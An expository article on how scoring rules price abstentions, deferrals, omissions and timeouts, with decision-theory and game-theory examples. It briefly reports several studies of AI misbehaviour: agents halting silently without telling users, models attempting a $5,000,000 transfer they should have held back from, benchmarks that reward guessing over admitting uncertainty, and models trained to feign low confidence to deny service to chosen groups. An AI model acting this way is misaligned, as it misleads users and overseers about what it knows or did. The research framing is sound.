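# How scoring rules treat abstentions, deferrals and timeouts, and how they affect withholding

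## What counts as a non-answer, and why its score matters

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer some of its inputs. Its predictor produces an answer, and its selection function determines whether the system returns it. The selection function usually computes a confidence score for each input, and if the score is below a cutoff, the system returns a rejection symbol instead. Chow worked out the basic theory in 1957 for classifiers that incur a fixed penalty for each rejection, and researchers have since extended it well beyond classification. For example, *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasting. A second model estimates the size of each forecast's error from recent data, and the system withholds the forecasts with the largest estimated errors.

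Non-answers are most clearly attractive when a wrong answer does more damage than no answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a car that slows down or stops in dense fog, a diagnostic model that flags an unclear tumour for a radiologist, and a lender's model that passes a borderline application to a human analyst. But the journey then takes longer, the radiologist spends time on the scan, and the applicant waits. Anyone who scores such a system therefore has to set a penalty for non-answers as well as errors, and the penalty for a non-answer can equal or exceed that for a wrong answer.

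Two numbers describe how a selective system behaves before anyone attaches prices. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. If s(X) = 1 marks the inputs that the system accepts, f(X) is its answer and Y the truth, then

coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

selective risk = P[f(X) ≠ Y | s(X) = 1].

Selective risk matters to a patient whose scan the system has accepted because, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out, it estimates the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. But the calculation leaves out declined cases, so a system can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions. Researchers therefore report selective risk together with coverage, the share of cases the system answers, or combine the two into a summary metric.

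### Four ways of not answering

A non-response is any outcome without an answer, and it can happen in four ways. These can look alike from outside, but they have different causes and often receive different scores.

Abstention is a declared decision not to answer. For example, a shop assistant abstains by saying "I don't know" when a customer asks whether a paint suits bathroom walls. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists three kinds of reason to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model may not know enough, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. The survey also describes partial abstention, where a model says it can't answer and then guesses anyway. A scorer has to decide in advance whether that guess counts. The survey classes ignoring the question or answering a different one as a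 failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

Deferral passes the case to another decision-maker, as when a pharmacist sends a customer with a strange rash to a doctor. The case still gets an answer, and the expert's mistakes and fees count toward the system's loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines that loss as the classifier's loss where it predicts and the expert's loss, plus an optional fee, where it defers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same accounting, with a consultation fee for each expert. The penalty for deferring therefore depends on the expert's accuracy and fee. A classifier that is 90% sure should still defer if the expert is right 95% of the time and charges nothing. If the penalty for deferring is the same for every case, Mozannar and Sontag's formula reduces to Chow's setting, where rejection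 carries a fixed penalty.

An omission is an undeclared non-response, as when a colleague answers two of the three questions in an email and leaves out the third. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with agents (language models that act through software tools). It used 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act; in the other, a single planted defect, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means that it should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, the agents properly refused or asked in 59.9% of the runs that called for it. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't say that they were holding back. The paper counts these silent halts as failures because the user learns nothing they could act on.

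A timeout happens when a system doesn't give an answer within the allowed time, number of steps or text length. Scoring rules treat timeouts differently. *EffGen* (2026), which tests small language models as agents, marks every task that runs over five minutes as a failure. Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system tasks that agents carry out on the command line, instead grades whatever state the agent has left when time runs out. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Software* that 11.8% of these timed-out attempts pass, so some runs logged as timeouts did contain an answer.

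Withholding means not giving an answer that one could have given, whether out of caution or for another reason. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report artificially low confidence for chosen groups of people, and so deny them service under the pretence of uncertainty, while the model's overall accuracy stays high. Counting abstentions would not distinguish these cases from real uncertainty.

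### One hundred questions, two systems

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points (the error penalty), and a non-answer loses c points (the non-response penalty). Either penalty may be zero.

Suppose we want to know which of two systems does better on the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B answers 60, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 40%, while B has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of about 17%.

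If abstentions carry no penalty (c = 0), A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 50 − 10λ, so B leads once λ exceeds 1/3. If abstentions carry the same penalty as errors (c = λ, a symmetric penalty), B loses λ on each of its 10 errors and 40 abstentions and scores 50 − 50λ, so A leads at every λ.

| Error penalty λ | System A | System B, abstention free | System B, symmetric penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
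| 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | 20 | −100 |

Suppose the two systems give identical answers to the 60 questions that both attempt. The difference in their scores then comes from A's 40 extra answers, of which 10 must be right and 30 wrong. With free abstention, these guesses add 10 − 30λ points to A's score. That total is zero at λ = 1/3, so at that penalty a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right has the same expected score as abstaining. One in four is therefore the answer threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering has the higher expected score. With a symmetric penalty, B loses λ points on each of the 40 questions, while A loses λ on each of 30 and gains 10 points from the rest. Because an abstention now scores the same as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

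The last column also shows that, contrary to intuition, harsher penalties can favour the less careful system. Under a symmetric penalty, A's lead is 10 + 10λ, which grows with the penalty. Someone who triples the penalty for errors to encourage caution, but also triples the penalty for non-responses, makes the cautious system look worse. B can lose its advantage even when c is below λ. At λ = 1, B leads by 20 points when abstentions carry no penalty, and a non-response penalty of half a point eliminates that lead.

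Ordinary accuracy gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so it is the symmetric penalty with both deductions set to zero, as in the top row of the table. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the main tests of language models work this way. In their comparison, a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise similar one that signals its uncertainty and never invents facts.

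### Where a rule can act

So far, A and B are fixed, and the rule only ranks them. Whether a rule changes a system's behavior depends on when it is applied.

Grading a run after it ends doesn't change what the agent did. When Liu and colleagues gave silent halts partial credit instead of none, the ranking of the models also stayed essentially the same. Grades can still shape later systems, because developers select and tune models by their results. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models to do well on tests, and that the tests reward guessing. Their argument doesn't require a model ever to see the marking scheme.

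The answerer receives a stated scoring rule along with the question. One wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) begins "Answer only if you are >75% confident" and then sets the scores at −3 for a mistake, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". Under another, abstention counts as incorrect, which is a symmetric penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses competitive-exam scoring, with 4 points for a correct choice, a loss of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining (λ = 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2 on the scale used here). The experimenters removed the correct option from its questions, so abstaining is always best, but the rule doesn't reveal this. To follow a stated rule, the answerer has to understand it, estimate their own chance of being right, compare that chance with the threshold the rule implies, and act on the result.

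A training reward can shape a model's behaviour even if the model is never told the scoring rule. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn more reward more likely, and the tendency remains after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise guessing. They report that it often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. To address this, they have the model state its confidence and add a reward term that penalises the squared gap between that number and the outcome.

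The same rule can be used at more than one of these points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) grades all its methods, and trains some of its models, with a rule that gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK", where τ is the confidence level the question asks for. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is equivalent to λ of about 5.7 with no penalty for abstaining. When the model answers directly, however, an empty output (omission) or a cut-off one (timeout) counts as an error and scores −τ, so the penalty for not answering depends on how the model fails to answer.

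### Pressures that the rule may leave out

The score is rarely the only influence on an answerer. Time limits, high stakes and an audience that dislikes silence can also change how often it answers, each in a different way.

A time limit restricts what the answerer can finish but doesn't change the points given for each outcome. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, over half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness than in another at the standard limit, but most of that gap closed when the experimenters allowed up to 32 times as long, so much of what looked like inability was slowness. The timeouts aren't evidence of caution either, because an agent that runs out of time hasn't chosen to withhold anything.

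High stakes make mistakes more harmful, whether or not the score reflects it, but the agents tested by Liu and colleagues showed no sign of extra care where an action might be irreversible. About half the tasks asked the agent to change something (send an email, delete a file), and the rest asked only for a report. Among tasks that called for holding back, the agents did so in 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. For people and institutions, high stakes can also reduce abstention. An inconclusive scan that leads to a second test does little harm, but one that ends the investigation may do as much harm as a wrong all-clear.

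An audience that dislikes abstentions adds a penalty that appears in no marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues observe that students bluff on written exams, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence in language models partly to training on human ratings, which rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. In the hundred-question example, this penalty acts as a hidden c. Suppose the published rule sets λ = 1 and lets B abstain without penalty, but the people who rate its responses mark each "I don't know" down by the equivalent of half a point. B then loses its 20-point lead.

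## Decision theory: when a scoring rule makes it worth answering

The one-in-four threshold in the hundred-question example comes from a general formula. Let p be the answerer's own estimate of the chance that their best answer is right. If they answer, they gain 1 point with probability p and lose λ points with probability 1 − p, so their expected score is p − (1 − p)λ. If they don't answer, they score −c for certain. Answering is therefore at least as good as not answering when

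p − (1 − p)λ ≥ −c.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(1 + λ) ≥ λ − c, and dividing by 1 + λ gives the answer threshold:

p ≥ (λ − c) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If non-answers score zero, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 75% sure. A 1-point penalty for non-answers lowers this threshold to 50%, and a 3-point penalty lowers it to zero. If the non-answer penalty c is larger than the wrong-answer penalty λ, the threshold is negative, and even an answer known to be wrong scores more than not answering. An agent that faces such a penalty for timeouts should submit any answer rather than let time run out.

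A hidden penalty for abstaining also lowers the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. At λ = 1, if human raters deduct half a point for each "I don't know", the threshold falls from 50% to 25%.

### Symmetric penalties and changes of scale

Answering instead of staying silent changes the expected score by p(1 + λ) − (λ − c). When silence and a wrong answer carry the same penalty (c = λ), the change is p(1 + λ), which is positive for any p above zero. The threshold for answering is therefore zero, whatever the size of the penalty.

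Rescaling the scores leads to the same result. If a right answer scores R, a wrong answer W and no answer N, the threshold is (N − W)/(R − W). Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged because the number cancels in the division, and adding the same number to all three leaves it unchanged because the number cancels in the subtractions. An exam that gives 4, −1 and 0 therefore has the same 20% threshold as one that gives 1, −1/4 and 0. A symmetric penalty gives scores of 1, −λ and −λ. Adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is ordinary accuracy. System A's lead of 10 + 10λ points is therefore its ten-answer lead in accuracy multiplied by 1 + λ.

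Raising both penalties by the same factor changes the threshold for answering, because a right answer still earns one point. If the penalty for not answering is always a fraction r of the penalty for an error (c = rλ), the threshold is (1 − r)λ/(1 + λ). This rises towards 1 − r as λ grows but never reaches it. So when the penalty for not answering is half the penalty for an error, a guess with a 50% chance of being right always has a higher expected score than not answering, however large the penalties are. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a threshold of exactly 1 − r, because its model penalises only errors and abstentions and gives no points for a right answer.

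### Chow's reject cost and the payment for abstaining

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated machine reading as a statistical inference problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's cutoff to a ratio. Its top is the extra cost of a rejection over a right answer, and its bottom is the extra cost of an error over a right answer. Because a gain is a negative cost, a right answer costs −1 on the scale used here, an error costs λ and a rejection costs c. The ratio is then (1 + c)/(1 + λ), which is the highest chance of error at which answering is still worthwhile. Subtracting it from 1 gives the answer threshold again.

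Later papers usually assign a loss of 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so the only remaining parameter is the reject cost, d. The rule is then to answer when p is at least 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a reject cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8, and points out that the classifier doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, only to determine which side of 0.8 the probability is on.

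Another common form gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. The threshold is then t itself. These are the translations for λ = 3:

| Non-response penalty c | Answer threshold, and payment t for abstaining | Chow's reject cost d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Awarding t points for an abstention gives the same threshold for answering as scoring abstentions at zero with an error penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), so t = 0.75 corresponds to λ = 3 and t = 0.9 to λ = 9. The two rules produce different scores, though. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that when abstentions earn t points, the possible gain over a system that always abstains shrinks as t rises. At t = 0.9, a system that answers everything correctly beats one that always abstains by only 0.1 points per question.

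The number of options also affects whether a threshold ever leads to abstention. For problems with two classes, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restricts Chow's threshold to at least 1/2. A lower threshold would never lead to abstention, since the likelier class always has a probability of at least 1/2. With k options, the likeliest has a probability of at least 1/k, so a threshold below 1/k has no effect.

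This matters for the classical exam penalty, which deducts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer and nothing for a blank. Putting λ = 1/(k − 1) and c = 0 into the formula gives

[1/(k − 1)] / [k/(k − 1)] = 1/k.

With four options, a blind guess gains 1 point a quarter of the time and loses 1/3 of a point otherwise, so its expected gain is zero. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains 1/9 of a point on average. This penalty therefore removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but a student who wants the highest expected score never has a reason to leave a blank. The penalty λ would have to exceed 1/2 before a student who has ruled out one option would do better by not answering.

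So far every error has carried the same loss. When losses differ, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss of the prediction is at least the loss for rejecting. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5. If the chance of a tumour is m, reporting "clear" has an expected loss of 10m and reporting "tumour" has one of 1 − m. Both exceed 0.5 when m is between 5% and 50%, so the model should refer those scans. It needs 95% confidence to report that a scan is clear, but only 50% to report a tumour.

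### Deferral

When a system can defer, the expert's expected score takes the place of −c. Let q be the chance that the expert is right about this case, and suppose the expert's right and wrong answers earn the same scores as the system's own. Deferring then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)λ, minus the fee. The system should answer for itself when

p ≥ q − fee/(1 + λ).

Mozannar and Sontag prove the rule for the case without a fee, where the system defers whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. With λ = 3, an expert who is right 95% of the time and a fee of 0.2 points, the threshold for answering is 90%. Raising the fee to 2 points lowers the threshold to 45%.

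The q in the formula is the expert's chance of being right on the individual case, so the expert's average record can mislead. A model's low confidence alone is not a reason to defer, because the expert may do no better on the same case. If a scan is so blurred that the radiologist would be right only half the time, a model that is 55% sure should answer, however good the radiologist is on clear scans.

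A scoring rule can also make a system defer to someone less accurate. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at α times the expert's error plus a constant β, and the penalty for the system's own error at 1. Suppose α is 1/2, because the operator bears only half the blame for an expert's mistakes, and β is close to zero. The expected penalty for deferring to an expert who is right 60% of the time is then about 0.2. If a model gives its answer a 75% chance of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 0.25, so it defers to an expert who is more likely to be wrong. Counting every deferral as an error creates the opposite problem, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then scores better than deferring to an expert who is right 95% of the time.

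Mozannar and Sontag also show why comparing two confidence scores may not be enough when the classifier is still in training. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line. If the classifier is first trained on all the cases, its line doesn't separate the classes well in either group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The penalty for deferring therefore affects what the system learns as well as when it answers.

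### Time and timeouts

An agent with time left can keep working instead of answering or declining. Another step is worthwhile if the expected gain in score outweighs the added delay and computing.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer, a wrong answer loses λ = 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. Answering now has an expected score of −0.6, so the agent should abstain. Now suppose it can first run a test that is equally likely to raise its confidence to 90% or lower it to 30%. At 90% it would answer, with an expected score of 0.6, and at 30% it would abstain. Its expected score with the test is therefore 0.3, so the test is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.3 points.

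Under a symmetric penalty, the same test is worth nothing. The agent would answer after either result, with an expected score of 0.6 after one and −1.8 after the other. The average is −0.6, the same as without the test. A symmetric penalty therefore removes the reward for withholding an answer, and also removes the reward for checking it unless the check finds a better answer.

Deadlines matter most when a timeout scores worse than a declared abstention. Suppose running the test has no score penalty but carries a 10% risk of running out of time, and a timeout counts as an error. The expected score from continuing is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.03, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so the agent should say "I don't know" before time runs out. If a timeout also scored 0, the agent should continue.

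The number of attempts allowed has a similar effect on coverage. Aksu models a system that generates an answer, submits it to an imperfect checker, tries again after each rejection and abstains after a set number of failures. In one of the paper's settings, the generator is right 55% of the time, and the checker passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then passes with probability 0.53, and an answer that passes is right 83% of the time. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises coverage from 53% to about 90% and leaves that 83% unchanged. At λ = 3 with no penalty for abstaining, each attempt adds about 0.17 points on average, so another attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty for making it is smaller than that. Aksu assumes that attempts are independent, so the tenth is worth as much as the first. If repeated failure suggests that the question is hard, the value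 of another attempt falls with each rejection, and at some point the system should stop.

### Caps on risk and floors on coverage

Some operators can't set a penalty for non-answers, for example because they would have to weigh deaths from errors against hours spent on referrals. They may instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same form of policy as a fixed penalty for rejecting. The system finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss, accepts it if that loss is below a cutoff and rejects it if the loss is above. It may have to decide at random on cases exactly at the cutoff to meet the target. The approaches differ in how the operator's target determines the cutoff.

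In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 50 have a 4% chance of error, 30 have a 16% chance and 20 have a 40% chance. The operator caps selective risk at 10%. Answering the first 80 produces 6.8 expected errors, a risk of 8.5%. The system can answer four of the hardest questions as well before it reaches the cap, for a total of 84 answers and 8.4 expected errors. A coverage floor of 84% gives the same policy, as does a rejection penalty of 0.4 if the system breaks ties the same way.

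Under a 10% cap, the system answers some questions that it has a 40% chance of getting wrong, because the cap applies to the average and the easy questions make up for the hard ones. The system can therefore answer a question in one batch and refuse the same question in another. Without the 50 easiest questions, it couldn't answer anything and stay under the cap, since the safest remaining question has a 16% risk of error. With a reject cost of 0.4, it would still answer those 30 questions.

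An operator who has chosen a cap can work out how many rejections it implicitly treats as equal to one error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), building on Chow's work of 1970, shows that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. In the example, if ten more borderline questions were still being answered, rejecting them would prevent four errors, so the operator is implicitly treating one error as equal to two and a half rejections. Later rejections prevent fewer errors because the remaining answers are less likely to be wrong.

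### Paying people to skip

The same arithmetic applies to people who are paid to answer. In crowdsourcing, online workers label pictures or transcribe recordings for small payments, usually based on how much they complete, which encourages them to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a payment rule that makes workers skip a question when their confidence is below a threshold T and answer when it is above. The payment depends on a few "gold standard" questions to which the employer already knows the answers. Workers can't tell which questions these are.

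Adding up points would be enough to produce the right threshold. Suppose each correct answer to a gold question earns one share of the budget, each skip earns T shares and each error earns nothing. A worker then gains by answering exactly when their confidence exceeds T. This is the payment-for-abstaining rule again. But someone who skips every question still collects a fraction T of the maximum pay.

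Under Shah and Zhou's multiplicative rule, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged and an error reduces it to zero. With T = 1/2, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer. If a worker's chances on different questions are independent, answering with confidence p multiplies the expected reward by p/T, so answering raises it exactly when p exceeds T. On questions with two options, someone who guesses at random expects 10 cents under this rule and 40 cents under the additive one.

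The rule looks severe, but Shah and Zhou prove that it is the only one that sets the right incentive and also meets a mild condition, that a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum pay. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T, who must be indifferent between answering and skipping. For two gold questions and a minimum of zero, it goes as follows:

- By the condition, one wrong answer and one skip pay nothing.
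- Indifference on the second question means that T × pay(wrong, right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong, wrong) = pay(wrong, skip) = 0.
- Pay can't be negative, so both terms must be zero, and one error therefore cancels the reward for a right answer elsewhere.
- Indifference on a question with no errors elsewhere means that T × pay(right, skip) = pay(skip, skip), so a right answer must multiply the reward by 1/T.

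In preliminary experiments with over 900 worker-task pairs, Shah and Zhou found that error rates fell significantly for the same or lower spending.

### From one threshold to a full scoring rule

A decision to answer or abstain shows only whether p is above or below one threshold. A proper scoring rule instead scores a stated probability, and the expected score is highest when one states one's true belief. Proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, a connection that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes and credits partly to Schervish (1989).

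Suppose a rule gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so its threshold is t. The answerer states a probability r, a computer draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the answer counts only if r is above t. Averaged over all values of t, the score is r − r²/2 if the answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. Someone who actually believes the answer has probability p of being right therefore expects pr − r²/2, which is highest at r = p. Apart from a fixed half-point for being right, this score is minus half the squared gap between r and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Damani and colleagues penalise the same squared gap in training.

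A scorer who cares mainly about decisions near 90% confidence can draw t from that region more often, and the rule stays proper as long as every region has some weight. A symmetric penalty puts all the weight on t = 0. Everyone with a chance of being right then answers, so the decision to answer gives no information about how confident they are.

### Where expected-score reasoning fails

When penalties are symmetric, so that a wrong answer and a non-answer score the same, answering can't score lower than silence, whatever the answerer believes and however much they dislike risk. Other thresholds are less robust because they assume that the answerer's probabilities are accurate, that they care only about the average score, and that more points are always better.

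A classifier that has to estimate its probabilities can answer when it should abstain. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of these probabilities, which real problems rarely allow. Suppose a model claims to be 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. If λ = 3 and abstaining scores zero, the model answers and loses 0.2 points per question on average.

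If the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, the operator can correct the probabilities or raise the cutoff. If it is overconfident about only some classes, a single cutoff no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, so *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate cutoff for each class. If the model is more confident on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right, it ranks them in the wrong order, and Rabanser explains that calibration alone can't repair ranking errors. A scorer who wants to measure knowledge separately from self-knowledge therefore has a reason to choose a symmetric penalty, since a model can follow it without estimating p.

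Risk aversion raises the confidence a worker needs before answering is worthwhile. Suppose a worker in the double-or-nothing scheme has 40 cents and knows that one gold question remains. Skipping keeps the 40 cents, while answering leads to 80 cents or nothing, so answering has the higher expected payment when the worker is more than 50% confident. But if the worker values money by its square root, 80 cents is worth only about 1.4 times as much to them as 40, and they should answer only when at least 71% sure. Shah and Zhou extend their results to workers who maximise the utility of their pay, but an employer has to know the workers' utility function to use this extension.

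In a contest where only rank counts, extra points matter only if they change the order. Suppose two contestants are half a point apart, only one of them has a question left, λ = 3 and abstaining carries no penalty. If the trailing contestant has the question, they should answer even at 30% confidence, where the expected score is −1.8, because abstaining guarantees defeat. If the leader has it, they should abstain even at 90% confidence, because they have already won and can only lose by answering. Over thousands of questions, luck mostly averages out and the system with the higher expected score usually ranks first, so the goals of maximizing expected score and maximizing the chance of winning or passing conflict most in short contests and for candidates close to a pass mark.

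## Game theory: when the audience draws conclusions from silence

In the cases so far, someone has fixed the penalty for a non-answer in points, fees or pay, but often nobody sets one. A job applicant who leaves her degree result off her CV breaks no rule, but an employer may assume that the result was poor. That assumption acts as a penalty, and its size depends on which other applicants leave theirs off and why.

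### Unravelling

Suppose a town's restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 (worst) to 5, with equal numbers at each grade. Each owner may display the grade in the window or leave the window empty. Customers go by the grade if they can see it. If they can't, they assume it is the average grade of all the restaurants with empty windows.

| Grades with empty windows | Grade that customers assume | Owners who gain by displaying |
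|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | those with a 4 or 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | those with a 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | those with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At first every window is empty and customers assume a 3, so owners with a 4 or 5 gain by displaying their certificates. Once they do, the average among the restaurants with empty windows falls to 2, and owners with a 3 gain by displaying theirs. This continues until only the restaurants with a 1 have empty windows, and customers know that an empty window means a 1.

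Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, independently proved versions of the unravelling argument. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Eventually, customers penalize an owner as much for an empty window as for the worst grade, creating a symmetric penalty that nobody announced. In an exam, such a penalty lowers the threshold for answering to zero and encourages guessing. Here it leads owners to reveal their true grades, because they can show or hide a certificate but can't make one up.

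The argument therefore fails if certificates are easy to forge. It also requires that displaying a certificate be little burden to its owner. If the burden is equivalent to losing 0.6 of a grade, the process stops one step early, because owners with a 2 would gain only 0.5 by moving from 1.5 to 2.

Customers also have to know that every owner has a grade to show. Suppose inspectors have visited only five of ten restaurants, and the other five have an average quality of 3. If the inspected restaurants with a 1 and a 2 also leave their windows empty, the average across all seven is 18/7, or about 2.6. Both owners then do better by hiding their grades, because customers can't tell them from owners who were never inspected. An owner with a 3 still displays the certificate. Hiding becomes less effective as inspections spread. If only one restaurant in 20 is uninspected, customers assume a grade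 of about 1.4 for an empty window, so an owner with a 2 displays the certificate.

### An audience that isn't suspicious enough

Even when all these conditions hold, customers have to draw the right conclusion from an empty window. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people do. In their game, a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed.

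Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. This suggests that senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too favourably. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so the error seems to lie in those beliefs. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information.

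In the restaurant example, suppose customers assume a grade of 2.5 when they see an empty window. Owners with a 1 or a 2 then leave their windows empty. The true average for those restaurants is 1.5, so customers overestimate them by a full grade. They may never find out, since a meal from a dirty kitchen often tastes fine. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

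The penalty for silence therefore depends partly on the audience. Silence can be as damaging as the worst possible disclosure if the audience is suspicious, but withholding is advantageous if the audience is trusting.

### Experts who avoid saying "I don't know"

Unlike a restaurant owner with a certificate, an expert can make up an opinion. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) quotes Daryl Morey's account of a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. He replied that this was because he wasn't certain, and they pointed out that clients were paying half a million dollars a year.

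To explain this behaviour, Backus and Little model a client who asks an expert which of two things is true, such as whether demand for a product is sensitive to its price. The question may be unanswerable, meaning that even a competent expert couldn't answer it from the available data. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. The client hears the expert's report, makes a decision and then judges how likely the expert is to be competent. In the simplest version, the expert cares only about that judgement.

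Suppose half of all experts are competent, one question in four is answerable, and the two possible answers are equally likely. Of 80 experts, 40 are competent, and 10 of these get an answerable question. If everyone is honest, those 10 answer and the other 70 say "I don't know". Thirty of the 70 are competent, so a client who hears "I don't know" thinks there is a 43% chance that the expert is competent. A client who hears an answer is certain that the expert is competent. The experts won't all stay honest, because one who doesn't know can raise their reputation from 43% to 100% by guessing.

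Checking the answer afterwards isn't enough to stop experts from guessing. Half of all guesses turn out right, and these still earn a reputation of 100%. A wrong guess leaves the expert at 43%, the same as "I don't know", because incompetent experts and competent ones with an unanswerable question have the same reasons to guess, and the client has no grounds for thinking that either is more likely to do it. On average, guessing earns about 71%. Even if the client treated every wrong answer as proof of incompetence, the average would be 50%, still above 43%.

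The harshest possible reaction doesn't deter guessing in this example, but it would with other numbers. Backus and Little argue that experts shouldn't believe such a threat. They require that the client's beliefs after an unexpected report fit some strategy experts could follow, and that those beliefs not depend on information that doesn't affect the experts' payoffs. Under that requirement, they find that checking the answer is never enough to make experts honest.

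Now suppose the client learns whether the question was answerable, but not whether the answer was right. A competent expert can tell when a question is unanswerable, and so knows that the client will catch a guess. If they say "I don't know", their reputation stays at 50%, because every honest expert would say the same. An incompetent expert can't tell which kind of question they have. Saying "I don't know" leaves them with a reputation of 50% on the three questions in four that are unanswerable and zero on the fourth, an average of 37.5%. Guessing gives them 100% on the one answerable question in four and zero on the rest, an average of 25%. Both kinds of expert now do better by admitting ignorance.

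| What the client checks | Expert without an answer | Average reputation after "I don't know" | Average reputation after a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either kind | 43% | 100% |
| Whether the answer was right | Either kind | 43% | 71% |
| Whether the question was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 37.5% | 25% |
| Both | Competent | 50% | 0% |
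| Both | Incompetent | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The check works by making the penalty for silence depend on the question. "I don't know" carries no penalty when nobody could have known the answer, and the same penalty as a wrong answer when a competent expert would have known it.

The result depends on how many questions are answerable. If half of them are, and the client checks only whether a question was answerable, an incompetent expert gains by guessing as long as the client expects everyone to be honest. In equilibrium, incompetent experts guess half the time. The check still leads competent experts to say "I don't know" when they should instead of bluffing.

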